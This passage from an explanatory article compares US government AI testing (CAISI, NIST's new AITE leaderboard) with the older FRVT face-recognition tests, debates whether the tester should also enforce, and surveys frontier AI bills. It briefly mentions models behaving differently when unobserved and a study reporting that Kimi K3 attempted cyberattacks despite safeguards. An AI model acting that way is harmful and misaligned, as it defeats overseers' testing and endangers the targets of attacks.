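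CAISI kept several of FRVT's practices: it keeps some test questions secret, names the models it tests and publishes estimates of uncertainty. But FRVT ranked every company that chose to enter, while CAISI chooses which models to report on. Its published reports include American models mainly for comparison, so readers can learn much more about how far China is behind than about whether an American model was safe to release.

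### An old-style test returns

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, copies FRVT's design more closely than anything CAISI has done. Developers volunteer their models for tests on secret data. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's name, scores and uncertainty on a leaderboard. Outside organisations can contribute data and a task, and in return learn how well leading models perform on it.

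AITE tests models on separate tasks and does not try to measure a model as a whole. Its first three tasks, according to NIST (2026), involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them tests for a dangerous ability. AITE opened with results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. Until then, NIST's *FAQs* advise readers not to assume that a model will do equally well on other data.

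NIST can test language models as it tested face recognition when a task is narrow and has a right answer. This approach does not work for the risks that most worried Anthropic and its allies, such as models helping with weapons or behaving differently when nobody is watching. Testers have had to develop new methods for these risks, and those methods depend much more on judgment and on developers' cooperation.

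### Should the body that measures also enforce?

People who want NIST to stay out of enforcement fear that it would lose the trust of the companies it tests. If NIST could block a release, a developer would have a reason to hide weaknesses and send lawyers along with its engineers. NIST's other work could also suffer, since companies that now tell it about security flaws might stop.

However, voluntary testing cannot stop a dangerous release, because a company can decline to take part or ignore the result. The Kimi K3 study found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers published this on 23 July 2026. The developer planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, and the testers had no power to delay that. An American regulator might not have been able to stop the developer either, because it is a Chinese company, but it could stop an American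 one.

Separating investigation from regulation would meet part of the objection. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides which aircraft may fly. NIST already has a role like the safety board's for building collapses. Under a 2002 law, its teams can enter the site and demand evidence, but they do not write or enforce building codes.

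Even with separation, companies would be warier than they were with FRVT, because they would know that a regulator was going to read the scores. That drawback seems acceptable for tests of the most dangerous abilities, but it would not be worth accepting for AITE or GenAI, where little harm follows if a company stays away.

Recent events also weaken the idea that NIST's lack of power protects its independence. In an August 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna complained that the administration had removed one CAISI leader, Collin Burns, after four days, and that the next, Chris Fall, had left after three months (Khanna, 2026). He also cited reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

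In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then known as CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But one of its partners, the company Scale AI, published a test of chemistry risks in late October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

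A company may trust a tester that cannot punish it, but the public also needs to trust the tester to publish unfavorable results. Powers set out in law, a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would probably do more to earn the public's trust than the lack of power to punish does.

### The center's powers and the bills before Congress

In December 2026, the center could test models that developers offered it or that anyone could download, and write voluntary guidance. Like the rest of NIST, it had no power to compel developers. The White House's framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

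The center has no law of its own. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought it gave the center too many responsibilities for the money it authorized. He proposed increasing the funding fivefold, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center would need.

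Three more ambitious proposals would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. All of them would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. They differ in how they would use testing:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave open what score a model needs.
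- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators inside a company could examine a model that its developer would never send to NIST, and this access would largely replace the submitted copy that FRVT relied on. They would still need to decide how much danger is too much, a limit that neither FRVT nor CAISI has ever had to set.
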